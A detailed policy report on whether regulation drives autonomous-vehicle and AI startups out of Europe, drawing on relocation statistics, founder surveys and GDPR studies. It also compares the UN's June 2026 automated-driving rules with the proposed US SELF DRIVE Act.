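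The rules matter more for the robotaxi business that Wayve plans with Uber. The Star's *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London* (2026) describes companies already competing in London in June 2026, but none can grow there without permits. If Britain is slow to issue them, Wayve can start in another city without moving its engineers, as Vay did.

### What American states show

The United States offers a natural experiment because its states share federal vehicle standards, a currency and a capital market but set their own rules on testing and driverless services. If those rules decided where firms put their head offices, many companies would have left California for Arizona and Texas.

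Uber came closest to publicly leaving California over its rules. In December 2016 it began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos with a safety driver at the wheel. California required a $150 permit for testing. Uber argued that it didn't need one because a human was watching the car at all times, which would make the system Level 2 rather than Level 3. The state's motor vehicle department disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars a week after the launch. The next day Uber sent its cars by lorry to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them and mocked California's bureaucracy.

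Only Uber's test cars left California, though people often say that regulation drove the company out. Its head office stayed in San Francisco, and the engineers who wrote the driving software were mostly in Pittsburgh. Uber had set up there in 2015 to hire people from Carnegie Mellon University, including about 40 from its robotics centre. In March 2017, less than three months after the cars left, Uber took out the Californian permit and resumed testing in San Francisco as well. The permit was cheap, so the dispute was over whether the state could require it at all.

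The same split is larger for driverless lorries. For years California issued no permits for automated lorries weighing more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), which closed the state to driverless freight. Companies went to Texas, where they had few requirements to meet before operating.

| Lorry developer | Head office | Main place of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Pittsburgh | Texas, with driverless freight between Dallas and Houston since 2025 |
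| Kodiak | Mountain View, California | Texas, with driverless lorries in the western oilfields |
| Torc, owned by Daimler Truck | Blacksburg, Virginia | Tests in Texas |
| Waabi | Toronto | Tests in Texas |
| Bot Auto | Houston | Texas |

Kodiak's next routes also start in Texas. Kellerhoff (2026) reports in *Autonome Lkw* that the company plans to run lorries for the haulier DTL from Dallas to Atlanta, 1,248 kilometres away, and to El Paso. Kodiak charges by the mile for the driving system and still needs people for refuelling, breakdowns and remote support. Some of the remote control equipment comes from Vay, whose engineers in Berlin therefore contribute to freight runs in Texas that they could not have tried at the same scale in Germany.

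Four of the five developers keep their head offices elsewhere. Some would have gone to Texas even if the rules had been the same, because of its long, mostly dry motorways and heavy freight traffic. California's ban was the deciding factor for the others.

Robotaxi companies are even more concentrated in California. Waymo has its head office in Mountain View and Zoox in Foster City, both close to San Francisco, and each began its work there although California has the strictest automated driving rules of any large state. Stanford supplied many of the first engineers, and the venture capital firms are nearby. California also refuses to enforce most contracts that stop an employee from joining a competitor, so a company there can hire a rival's engineers. This employment rule may have influenced where the industry settled more than any driving permit did.

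There are exceptions, such as Bot Auto, which has its head office in Houston, close to its routes. Avride, which belongs to the Amsterdam company Nebius, runs its business from Austin. Tesla moved its head office from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021, four years before it opened a robotaxi service there. Musk attributed the move to housing costs and lack of space in California, and he had also quarrelled with local officials who closed his factory during the pandemic. In 2023 Tesla made Palo Alto its global engineering headquarters, so its move out of California was only partial.

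The comparison within the United States probably understates how much rules could affect which continent a company chooses. A company in San Francisco can send cars to Phoenix by lorry overnight, and an engineer can visit them on a day trip. A company in Munich that tests in Phoenix faces visas, a nine-hour time difference and a second set of investors and lawyers. If these difficulties are great enough, it may move its engineers there too. California also always offered companies a way to test passenger cars, whereas Germany had no general legal route for remote driving until December 2025.

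### Foreign companies that come to Europe

Foreign companies choose European bases in much the same way. Pony.ai, the Chinese supplier of Verne's software, made Luxembourg its first European base. It agreed to work with the government in 2024 and received a testing permit in April 2025. Luxembourg offered a government willing to help and a place inside the EU's approval system, but with fewer than 700,000 people it was too small to have been attractive as a taxi market. Pony.ai can use what it learns there in larger countries, and the ride-hailing firm Bolt wants to bring Pony.ai's cars to other parts of Europe.

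Pony.ai's history shows that permission can matter more when a company already has a base in another country. Its founders started it in Fremont, California, in 2016 and also built a large operation in Guangzhou. California suspended its permit for driverless tests in 2021 after a car hit a road sign, and the next year withdrew its permit for tests with safety drivers because of problems with the drivers' driving records. The company concentrated on China, where it already had more customers and official support. That shift was already under way, and it is hard to say how much California's decisions added to it.

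In December 2019 Waymo bought Latent Logic, a University of Oxford spinout that simulated how human road users behave, and made Oxford its first engineering base in Europe. Almost seven years later, it was still waiting for a permit to carry passengers in London. Waymo therefore did not need permission to sell its service in Britain before basing engineers there.

More foreign firms are now entering the European market. The Star's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* reported in June 2026 that major companies were starting trials in several capitals. Many of the developers are American or Chinese, so Europe could end up with plenty of robotaxi services but few European companies writing the software. Faster approval would bring these services sooner but would do little by itself to change where their engineers work.

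### Companies missing from the comparison

All this evidence comes from companies that exist and that somebody has written about. The table leaves out robotaxi companies that were never founded. A German engineer, for example, might have looked at the licensing process and taken a job at BMW instead. The table also leaves out startups that failed before their first test drive.

A list of firms founded in Europe also leaves out Europeans who emigrated before they founded anything. Sebastian Thrun, a German computer scientist, led Stanford's winning team in a 2005 race for driverless cars and then started the Google project that became Waymo. Jan Becker, another German engineer, co-founded Apex.AI, which makes software for automated vehicles, in Palo Alto. European driving rules cannot have pushed Thrun out, since he moved to America in the 1990s, when nobody was trying to sell driverless cars.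 The rules may have influenced people who left more recently, but a list of firms founded in Europe would not show it.

Eleven firms are too few to estimate even the rate of visible moves. One of them, Starship, moved its head office to the United States. If the eleven were a random sample, which they are not, that result would be compatible with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 40 per cent, so relocation could be rare or a serious loss.

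The reasons companies give are also weak evidence, because founders have an incentive to blame a law they want changed and to praise Europe when asking a European bank for money. Vay's founder blamed the law and praised Europe within a year. What a company does with a new permission is more informative, because acting on it costs money.

Germany is a good place to see whether legal permission also decides which companies get started. If its rules had been holding back many firms, new ones should appear now that the country has legal routes for both driverless and remotely driven cars. Bliq, a Berlin startup, plans to seek German approval for cars without a safety driver, according to ntv's *Berliner Startup überholt die Robotaxi-Konkurrenz* (2026). Showing that permission has this effect would take many more startups like it, founded soon after the law changed and in greater numbers than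 in neighbouring countries without such a law.

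## How much does regulation weigh when AI startups leave Europe?

Only about one in 25 European startups with venture capital moves its head office abroad, and nearly all of those keep operating in their home country. Founders who have moved usually say American customers and investors mattered more than regulation. Regulation still contributes, mainly because differences between 27 sets of national rules make it harder to grow at home. There is much less evidence that strict EU laws such as the AI Act make companies leave. Most studies cover technology startups in general, so their findings apply only approximately to AI companies.

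### How many leave

The largest count of startup relocations comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. In *New evidence on startup relocation*, Domnick, Compano and colleagues (2026) found that between 3.3 and 4.3 per cent of European startups backed by venture capital had relocated, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of similar startups without such backing. The JRC examined almost 17,000 venture-backed startups, according to Science|Business, so roughly 550 to 730 of them had moved. Of these, 97 per cent kept some operations at home, and about a quarter of the chief executives stayed behind.

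Politicians more often quote a larger figure. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, wrote in his 2024 report, *The future of European competitiveness*, that 40 of the 147 European "unicorns" (startups that have reached a value of more than $1 billion) founded between 2008 and 2021 had moved their head offices abroad. That is 27 per cent, which people often round up to 30. *In search of EU unicorns* (Testa, Compañó and colleagues, 2022) gives the same count and adds that 32 of the 40 went to the United States, seven to the United Kingdom and one to Israel.

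A third figure, about 10 per cent, concerns scaleups, which are established startups that are expanding quickly. The EIB's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) attributes it to Draghi. It is close to the result in *The European scale-up ecosystem*, where Patzig, Claisse and colleagues (2024) found that 35 of 237 EU-founded companies had relocated. Fratto, Gatti and colleagues (2024) used that count in *The scale-up gap* and put the share that had left the Union at 12 per cent. In *Venture Capital and the International Relocation of Startups*, Weik, Achleitner and Braun (2024) found a rate between the JRC's and the one for scaleups.

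| Source | Companies counted | Share that moved |
|---|---|---|
| Domnick and colleagues | Almost 17,000 European startups with venture capital | 3.3 to 4.3% |
| Weik, Achleitner and Braun | 11,000 startups with venture capital, from 17 European countries | 6% |
| Fratto and colleagues | 237 EU-founded companies worth $500 million to $10 billion | 12% left the EU, 3% moved within it |
| Testa and colleagues | 147 EU unicorns | 27% |

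The share that moves rises with the value of the companies, so these figures are consistent. The JRC's rate and Draghi's are compatible if startups that move are eight to eleven times as likely to become unicorns as those that stay. That could be because the most promising startups move, or because moving helps a startup reach a value of $1 billion. We can't tell which from Draghi's figure, but it does mean that Europe loses more value than the number of departures suggests. Weik, Achleitner and Braun found that the 6 per cent of startups that moved held 17 per cent of the value that all the startups had created.

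Researchers also define relocation differently. In about half of the scaleup relocations, the company opened a second head office abroad and kept the first. Some of the others may have been part of a sale, since 73 per cent of the scaleups that both moved and were sold did both in the same year. In these cases the founder may have moved because the buyer wanted it.

Like the list of driving companies, these counts leave out Europeans who founded their companies abroad, even those who hire their engineers in Europe. The JRC's rate therefore understates how many European founders run American companies.

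European scaleups were moving abroad before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in 2018 and before the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, though people now blame these laws for the departures. Mind the Bridge, an innovation advisory firm, reported in 2017 that about 14 per cent of European scaleups had moved their head office abroad while keeping substantial operations at home, and that 82 per cent of those had chosen the United States. Mind the Bridge defined scaleups differently, so its figure can't be used to tell whether departures have since increased or decreased.

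### What founders told the European Investment Bank

For their 2026 study, the EIB and the Commission hired the consultancy EY to ask founders why they had moved. EY listed 440 companies, nearly all founded in the EU and since moved elsewhere, and contacted all of them. Ninety-one gave interviews, and the study used 71 of these. Of those 71 companies, 55 had moved to the United States, 13 to the United Kingdom, and one each to Dubai, Singapore and New Zealand.

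All 71 companies had moved only partially. Typically a company set up an American holding company, hired salespeople in the United States and sent a founder over for a while to meet investors and customers. The engineers stayed in Europe. Sometimes the American company was little more than a shell that made the business look American to investors and clients.

In the EIB's study, access to markets and funding were the main reasons for leaving, in every sector and at every stage of growth. More flexible regulation was in the next group of reasons, along with easier access to growth capital, international talent, and better local support for ambitious companies. The study looked separately at what finally triggered a move, and the most important trigger was investors' preference for American companies. In 11 cases, investors had explicitly asked the company to relocate, and many other founders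 moved because they expected to be asked later.

The founders complained about many regulations. They thought the AI Act slowed experiments at a stage when speed matters most, and they feared GDPR penalties for minor mistakes. They disliked Germany's monthly tax filings, the need for notaries in some countries, and laws that make it slow and expensive to dismiss employees. But they kept their engineers in Europe, under the same employment laws, because European engineers are good and cost less than American ones. They praised the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia for their flexible regulators, yet only one of the 71 companies had moved to the Gulf.

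The EIB warns that the sample is not representative and that the study's conclusions don't apply to all EU startups. A bigger problem is that EY interviewed almost no founders who had stayed. If those founders complain about the AI Act just as much, the Act does not explain why the others left. EY also asked for recommendations to EU policymakers, which gave founders an incentive to blame laws they wanted changed. The EIB has an interest in the result too, because it finances startups and a finding that they are short of money supports its work.

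### Why investors ask for a Delaware parent

A Munich startup can become an American company without moving any of its staff. Its owners create a corporation in Delaware and exchange their shares in the German company for shares in the American one, a process founders call a flip. The German company becomes a subsidiary and can carry on as before.

American investors prefer startups to be registered in Delaware mostly because they know the system. Delaware has a specialist business court and a long record of decisions on disputes between founders and investors. A fund can use the same contracts for every company it backs, instead of learning the company law of each country where it invests. A founder can register a Delaware company online in a day or two, while some EU countries require a notary even to issue new shares. American tax law also exempts some gains on shares in small companies,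 but only if the company is an American corporation. Y Combinator, a Californian programme that funds very young companies, invests only in those registered in the United States, Canada, Singapore or the Cayman Islands.

Investors also think about how they will sell their shares. Fratto and colleagues report that 30 per cent of EU scaleups that relocated were later acquired, against 15 per cent of those that stayed. Companies that moved were also more likely to list on a stock exchange (32 per cent against 23 per cent). Better companies may be more likely to move, so the move probably explains only part of these differences.

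These reasons concern company law, tax and the sale of shares. A flip doesn't change the rules on a startup's products, because the GDPR, the AI Act and the vehicle rules apply to companies that serve people in the EU, wherever the parent is registered.

Most American investors don't make relocation a condition. Fratto and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Weik and Braun that about one in ten early American investments leads the European startup to relocate. Vasco Pereira da Silva of Allied for Startups, a lobby group, told Science|Business that many of the founders in the EIB study had needed to incorporate in the United States to get funding. The study records an explicit request in 11 of 71 cases, or 15 per cent, though counting unspoken expectations would raise that figure. According to Testa and colleagues, all the main American funds had opened European branches by 2022, mostly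 in London.

Exit taxes affect when companies move. Germany, France and the Netherlands may tax a company's unrealised gains when it transfers its legal seat or intellectual property abroad. A new startup has almost nothing to tax, but a successful one may owe a great deal, so founders who had been through the process advised others to incorporate in the United States as early as possible. A tax that discourages mature companies from leaving may therefore lead young ones to go sooner, which fits the finding by both the JRC and the Munich researchers that startups usually relocate young.

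### Surveys by companies and trade groups

Industry surveys make regulation look more important than the EIB's interviews do. They also come mostly from organisations that want the regulations changed.

In October 2025 the App Association, an American trade group for small software companies, published a survey conducted on both sides of the Atlantic. Nearly 60 per cent of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products, and a third had removed or downgraded features to comply (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of the association's funding, and Apple has fought several EU rules.

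The same survey found that 44 per cent of small American companies also blamed regulation for delays, although the United States has no general AI law. The difference between the continents is therefore about 15 percentage points, much smaller than the European figure alone suggests. Jones does not report how many companies answered or how the association worded its questions. The results also concern late or reduced products, which a company can have without considering a move.

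DutchBasecamp, which supports startups, ran a 2026 survey of founders with the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports that 24 per cent of the founders had moved their head office because of regulation or were considering it. It also reports that 45 per cent had paused or cancelled features, and nearly a quarter spent more than 30 per cent of their budget on compliance.

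The 24 per cent combines people who have moved with those who are thinking about it. If the JRC's rate applied to these founders, about one in six of that group would have moved. The survey's title, *The Realities of Scaling in Europe*, would mainly attract founders who had found scaling difficult, and CCIA published the survey while lobbying to simplify the EU's digital laws. The results are still useful as a list of founders' complaints, but they are a poor guide to how many will leave.

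When surveys ask founders why they would leave, capital tends to come first. Amazon's cloud business surveyed Belgian startups, with a focus on AI, and found that a third were considering leaving Europe. The Brussels Times' *Amazon study says third of Belgian startups want to leave Europe* gives the AI startups' reasons:

- more venture capital elsewhere (56 per cent)
- an easier path to becoming an international company (50 per cent)
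- better access to global markets (46 per cent)
- lower operating costs (44 per cent)

Amazon has disputes with EU regulators, so it had no reason to hide complaints about regulation. Some of the answers about growth and costs may still reflect such complaints.

The Dutch Startup Association surveyed 45 startups, which according to IO+ was 13 per cent of all Dutch startups that had raised money in the past year. In follow-up interviews, founders gave three main reasons for leaving. The first was the shortage of capital, the second was Europe's small, fragmented markets, and the third, according to Silicon Canals, was regulation, especially rules that differ between EU countries.

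### Strict rules and fragmented rules

Founders use "too much regulation" to mean both strict rules, which require a lot of a company, and fragmented rules, which differ from country to country even if each one is modest. The AI Act is mainly a strict law, with one text for the whole Union. Company law, employment law and tax are fragmented. Governments can fix fragmentation without lowering their standards by agreeing on common rules.

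Most of what companies do fits fragmented rules better than strict ones. In the DutchBasecamp survey, 58 per cent of founders had delayed entering another EU country, and more than half had avoided at least one country over regulatory concerns. A law that was strict but identical everywhere would make the first country expensive to enter but add little cost for the second. ITPro also reports that much of the cost came from uncertainty about what compliance would require, a third problem that clearer guidance could reduce.

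According to JRC figures reported by Science|Business, 14.9 per cent of Romania's venture-backed startups had relocated, compared with 8.8 per cent of Bulgaria's, 7.7 per cent of Lithuania's and 1.9 per cent of Italy's and Spain's. The GDPR applies in all five countries, so it cannot explain why a Romanian startup is nearly eight times as likely to leave as an Italian one. A small home market and a lack of local investors explain the difference better, since a Romanian company has to look abroad for customers and investors much sooner, and then has to deal with another country's rules. EU laws may still raise the relocation rate by a similar amount in every member state, which this comparison would not show.

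Draghi argues that fragmentation also explains much of the shortage of venture capital. He reasons that a startup that can't easily expand across the Union has weaker prospects, so it needs less money and investors offer less. If he is right, a founder who says he left for American capital may really have left because of Europe's 27 sets of rules.

Fratto and colleagues provide some support for this. By age ten, EU scaleups had raised about half as much as San Francisco ones. But EU companies whose main fund came from outside the Union raised money no faster than those with a European fund. If a shortage of European money were the whole problem, foreign backing should have helped them catch up.

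Europe nonetheless has a shortage of money for startups. Between 2013 and 2023, American investors opened 137 venture funds of more than $1 billion, compared with 11 in the EU. Europeans keep more of their savings in bank deposits than Americans do, and rely more on state pensions, which do not invest in startups. Common company rules would not change either of these.

Fragmentation also has causes other than law. Silicon Canals cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that trade barriers inside Europe are equivalent to a cost of about 44 per cent on goods and 110 per cent on services, compared with about 15 per cent in the United States. The Fund infers these costs from how little European countries trade with each other, so they also include differences in language and taste. Founders in the EIB study added that American companies buy new technology earlier and pay more for it. These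 advantages would remain even if every EU country adopted the same laws.

### What happened to investment after the GDPR

The GDPR is the best available test of whether a strict EU law reduces investment in startups, because it took effect on a known date in May 2018, when the United States had no comparable national law. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the two places before and after that date. In a working paper that November, they estimated that the law had reduced the number of weekly deals for EU technology companies by 17.6 per cent relative to American ones, and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6 per cent. They also found a decline in a later version, published in *Marketing Science* in 2021.

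These are large effects, but they cover only the first months, when investors knew least about how authorities would enforce the law. The method also assumes that European and American investment would otherwise have followed the same path. Because 2018 was an exceptionally good year for American venture capital, part of the estimated European loss may reflect the American boom. Over the longer period from 2013 to 2023, European investment rose fivefold, according to Fratto and colleagues, although it could have risen further without the GDPR.

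In a follow-up study, the same three economists found that the GDPR had discouraged distant investors more than nearby ones. An American fund has more trouble than a Lisbon fund judging how a Portuguese startup will cope with European law. This could affect where startups locate, since it gives American investors, who already prefer American companies, another reason to invest at home.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that about a third disappeared because of the GDPR and that the number of new apps fell by half. Knut Blind, Crispin Niebel and Christian Rammer studied German companies and found no fall in total product innovation, but a shift from radically new products to improvements of existing ones.

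None of these studies measured relocation. They support the view that a strict law can keep some startups from raising money or launching a product, and those companies don't appear in a count of departures. But relocating offers little protection against the GDPR, which also covers American companies with European customers. Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente, two Oxford economists, found that the law cut profits by about 8 per cent at companies exposed to it across 61 countries. Moving to Britain would not have helped, because Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

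### AI startups and the AI Act

AI startups have stronger commercial reasons to go to the United States than most other startups. Draghi reports that American companies receive 61 per cent of the world's funding for AI startups, and EU companies 6 per cent. Lazarus (2026) reports in *The AI boom is pulling Europe’s hottest startups to the U.S* that American investors also lead 73 per cent of the later funding rounds of European AI companies.

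Carl Fritjofsson, who runs the San Francisco office of the Stockholm venture fund Creandum, told Lazarus that European founders were moving to the United States faster than he had ever seen. He thought the main reason was that American companies buy more AI products. He also thought that President Trump had made the country "more AI-friendly when it comes to regulation", and that this outweighed tighter immigration rules, including a $100,000 fee for new skilled-worker visas. Investors like Fritjofsson see many of these decisions, but a fund with an American office also has a reason to recommend America.

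One of Creandum's investments suggests that AI startups may have less need to move than other startups. Lovable, a Swedish company whose software lets people build applications by describing them, reached annualised revenue of $400 million in February 2026 with 146 employees. American users signed up online before the company planned to expand to the United States. Companies that sell to large corporations usually still have to send a founder to meet them. In May 2026 Dust, a Paris startup that makes AI agents for businesses, raised $40 million in a round co-led by Sequoia, a leading Californian fund.

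Evidence about the AI Act itself mostly concerns what startups expect. In 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the text, the German initiative appliedAI surveyed 113 European AI startups. Half thought the Act would slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16 per cent were considering stopping AI development or moving outside the EU. A third expected their products to count as high-risk, roughly two to six times the share the Commission had predicted, so some of the fear may have come from misunderstanding the rules. ITPro reports that founders in 2026 were still citing uncertainty about obligations that did not yet apply to them.

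Economists will find the AI Act harder to study than the GDPR. The EU negotiated it just as ChatGPT set off an investment boom centred on California, and in the first quarter of 2026 American companies received 83 per cent of the world's venture capital. If researchers compared Europe with the United States before and after the Act, they would attribute much of the boom's effect to the law. A fairer test would be whether European startups whose products the Act treats as high-risk raise less money or move abroad more often than other AI startups in the same countries. Researchers will have to wait for good data, because the EU has postponed some of the Act's deadlines.

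## Are the two systems converging, and would that change where companies settle?

The American and European systems are converging on what evidence a maker of driverless software must have, but not on who judges it. In June 2026 the United States and the European Union both backed UN rules that require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. A bill in Congress would add a similar requirement to American law. European authorities would still examine the safety case before sale, while American officials would see it only if they asked. These reforms would make it easier to sell one system on both continents, but they address few of the reasons founders give for leaving Europe.

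### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted two texts on automated driving systems with much the same requirements. It needed two because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, whose members accept each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China and does not require members to accept foreign approvals. WP.29 can adopt a GTR only by consensus, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). The United States could therefore have blocked the GTR but voted in favour, as did the EU, China, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

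According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the draft GTR required a maker to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks from the first design until the vehicles are retired, with regular internal and external audits. The maker also had to define the conditions in which the software may drive, including road types, speeds, weather and light.

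Next, the maker must test the software in simulation, on a track and on public roads. Simulation can cover thousands of situations that a test fleet would rarely meet, but its results mean little if the simulated cars and pedestrians behave unrealistically. The maker must therefore show how far its simulator can be trusted, and an authority may ask for demonstrations or further tests. The results go into the safety case, which must show that no unreasonable risk remains. After release, the maker must monitor its vehicles, report safety problems to the authorities and use what it learns to revise its analysis. The vehicles must also record data in a standard format.

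Gardner (2026) notes in *UN Automated Driving Regulation* that the software must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. But the GTR sets no numerical thresholds. It requires, for example, that the software's driving "shall not cause a collision", and leaves the authority to decide how much evidence is enough. A Finnish official might ask for far more testing on ice than a Maltese one.

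Under Regulation 185, that difference could also affect other countries. In January 2026 a Swiss delegate asked whether the powers the text gives approval authorities would also apply to authorities receiving a foreign approval. The British delegate replied that only the authority granting the approval would have them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). As with EU approvals, a maker could choose the authority it expected to be most helpful, and other countries would depend on that authority's work.

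WP.29 is writing guidance on interpreting the rules and is already preparing changes to them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October requiring manufacturers to have an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. One such failure happened in San Francisco, where some Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic after a blackout knocked out the traffic signals.

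### Whom the UN rules bind

The UN sent Regulation 185 to the member countries on 30 July 2026. According to the United Nations (2026), it takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object, and any country may decline to apply it. UN News (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*) expected the rules to take effect within about a month, which does not match the six-month period.

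The EU would then have to add the regulation to its own list of requirements. This took 21 months for the DCAS rules on driver assistance. At the same pace, makers could not use Regulation 185 for ordinary EU approval until about October 2028. They would still have to satisfy each country's traffic and operating law.

The GTR does not bind any carmaker directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), governments that signed the 1998 agreement are expected to start adopting the GTR in their own law, and to tell WP.29 in writing if they find they cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its law. American standards must be objective, and a rule that software must respond suitably to other road users is not objective.

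The driving standard that NHTSA is preparing would set tests that let a maker "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The UN rules rely more on audits, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's delegate explained to WP.29 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). If both sides continue this way, a maker will need a safety case for Europe and test results for the United States, though it could use much of the same data for both.

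China is closer to the UN approach. On 30 July 2026 it published a binding standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Its delegate had told the UN working party in January that China was basing its national rules on the draft GTR and adding more detail.

### What the SELF DRIVE Act would change

Bob Latta, a Republican congressman from Ohio, introduced a bill in February 2026 that would move American law towards the UN approach. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would prohibit anyone from selling a Level 3, 4 or 5 system without first developing a safety case for it. FSD Supervised is a Level 2 system, so the bill would not cover it.

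The safety case would have to describe the hardware, the software, the conditions in which the system drives, and how the maker judged its tests. It would also have to explain how the system handles pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, and how it obeys local traffic law. Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and by July 2026 the company had recalled thousands of cars and suspended motorway driving because some had driven through roadworks at speed, according to Claims Journal.

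The bill keeps self-certification. The maker would write the safety case, and NHTSA could demand to see it but would not approve it. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, complained that makers would not have to submit safety cases routinely (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Even if NHTSA had not read the safety case before a crash, it could use it afterward. In a case like Cruise's, it could check whether the company had considered what its car should do if a person were trapped underneath.

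| | UN Regulation 185 | SELF DRIVE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the safety case before sale | An approval authority | Only the maker |
| Safety required | At least that of a competent and careful human driver | No unreasonable risk of crashes, death or injury |
| After release | The maker monitors its vehicles and reports problems | The maker reports serious crashes, and its mileage every quarter |
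| Local rules | Countries keep their traffic law and operating permits | States could not ban the sale of a vehicle that has a safety case |
| Status in December 2026 | Takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless enough countries object | Not law |

The bill is stricter than the European rules in one respect. It directs NHTSA to require a safety case for every version of the software by 30 September 2027, while European makers need permission only for updates that change what the authority approved. A company that updates its software every few weeks would have to keep revising its safety case, though the bill does not specify how large a change counts as a new version.

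The mileage reports would let researchers calculate crash rates for every driverless fleet, which they cannot do now. The requirement would last five years and would not cover driver-assistance systems, where the figures are worst.

Lawyers have doubts about how the safety case would work. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* points out that the bill uses subjective words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient". If NHTSA rejected a safety case because it found the argument weak, the maker could say that the standard was too vague to enforce.

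### State powers and the limit of 90,000

The override of state rules would matter most to companies choosing where to operate. States could no longer ban the sale or introduction of a vehicle that has a safety case, or require manufacturers to report serious crashes to them. They would keep their powers over traffic law, registration, insurance, inspections and congestion.

The bill's effect on California's permits is less clear. Sidley thinks states might keep the power to revoke a licence for vehicles already in use, because the bill's wording covers making and selling vehicles, not operating them. If courts agreed, California could still suspend a company as it suspended Cruise. Otherwise, an American company could launch in every state on its own assurance, and the gap between the United States and Europe would widen.

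A draft bill by Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would raise the exemption limit for vehicles without standard controls from 2,500 to 90,000 a year. The draft is separate from the SELF DRIVE Act, though the proposal is often linked with it. The higher limit matters to Zoox and to Tesla's Cybercab but not to Waymo, whose cars have steering wheels. The committee later approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act by 48 votes to 1, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*. Covington's summary of that act mentions a one-year deadline for deciding on exemptions but no higher limit, so the increase may have been dropped.

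The SELF DRIVE Act would provide a different way around the limit. It would let NHTSA allow some paid rides in vehicles that are still officially being tested, and it would stop federal standards from requiring manual controls in driverless vehicles that passengers can stop and exit.

### Where the bill stands

On 10 February 2026, a House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to send the SELF DRIVE Act to the full committee, according to BillTrack50. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had written the draft with Latta, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it. Opponents objected to the bill's override of state powers and wanted more data from companies. Trade unions also opposed it, while a group representing Waymo and carmakers lobbied for it (Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026)).

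Congress made more progress on lorries. In May the House transport committee voted 62 to 2 for a $580 billion transport funding bill that would require safety cases showing that driverless lorries are at least as safe as those with human drivers. School buses and lorries carrying hazardous loads would still need a person aboard. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) note in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that the framework resembles the SELF DRIVE Act in many ways. The vote suggests that requiring safety cases has wide support and that the disagreement over cars is mostly about state powers and data.

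The sponsors hoped to add the car rules to the funding bill, which was due by 30 September. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in mid-November activists were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the funding bill. This Congress ends at the start of January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse. Earlier versions of the SELF DRIVE Act failed in 2017 and 2021.

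### What the EU is loosening

The EU is raising limits on what makers may sell but still requires approval before sale. In an explanation reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, the Commission said it exempted automated valet parking from the limit of 1,500 vehicles a year because new UN rules on steering and braking had made ordinary approval of parking systems possible.

The same reasoning could soon apply to driverless taxis. In June WP.29 also adopted 92 amendments that adapt existing UN Regulations to automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Many of those regulations assumed a driver, a brake pedal and a steering wheel, as American standards do. Once the amendments apply, the Commission will have fewer technical reasons to keep the limit. Its March 2025 action plan for the car industry promised to extend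 unlimited approval to more uses, but by December 2026 only parking had it.

The same June meeting adopted the 02 series of the DCAS rules, so from early 2027 a maker whose system requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel in cities could get ordinary approval without a vote of the member states. FSD Supervised would not qualify because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel in town.

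The action plan also included at least three large cross-border test areas, starting in 2026. These would help lorry developers most. Kodiak's planned route from Dallas to Atlanta crosses five states under one set of federal vehicle rules, whereas a European route of that length would usually cross several countries, each with its own testing rules. But companies that used the test areas would still need permission to run a service afterwards, which Vay lacked in Hamburg.

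### The EU-US statement on car standards

In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU and the United States said they intended to recognise each other's car standards. This would be a much bigger change than the UN rules, but neither side can do it without new legal measures. More than a year later, Tesla still needed European approval for FSD Supervised.

Full recognition would benefit American carmakers more than European ones. No American standard covers ordinary driving by software, so if the EU accepted American standards in full, it could admit American driving software that no authority had examined, as South Korea did with Tesla's American-built cars. European carmakers would mainly save the cost of building a separate version of each car, since American law already lets them release software without approval.

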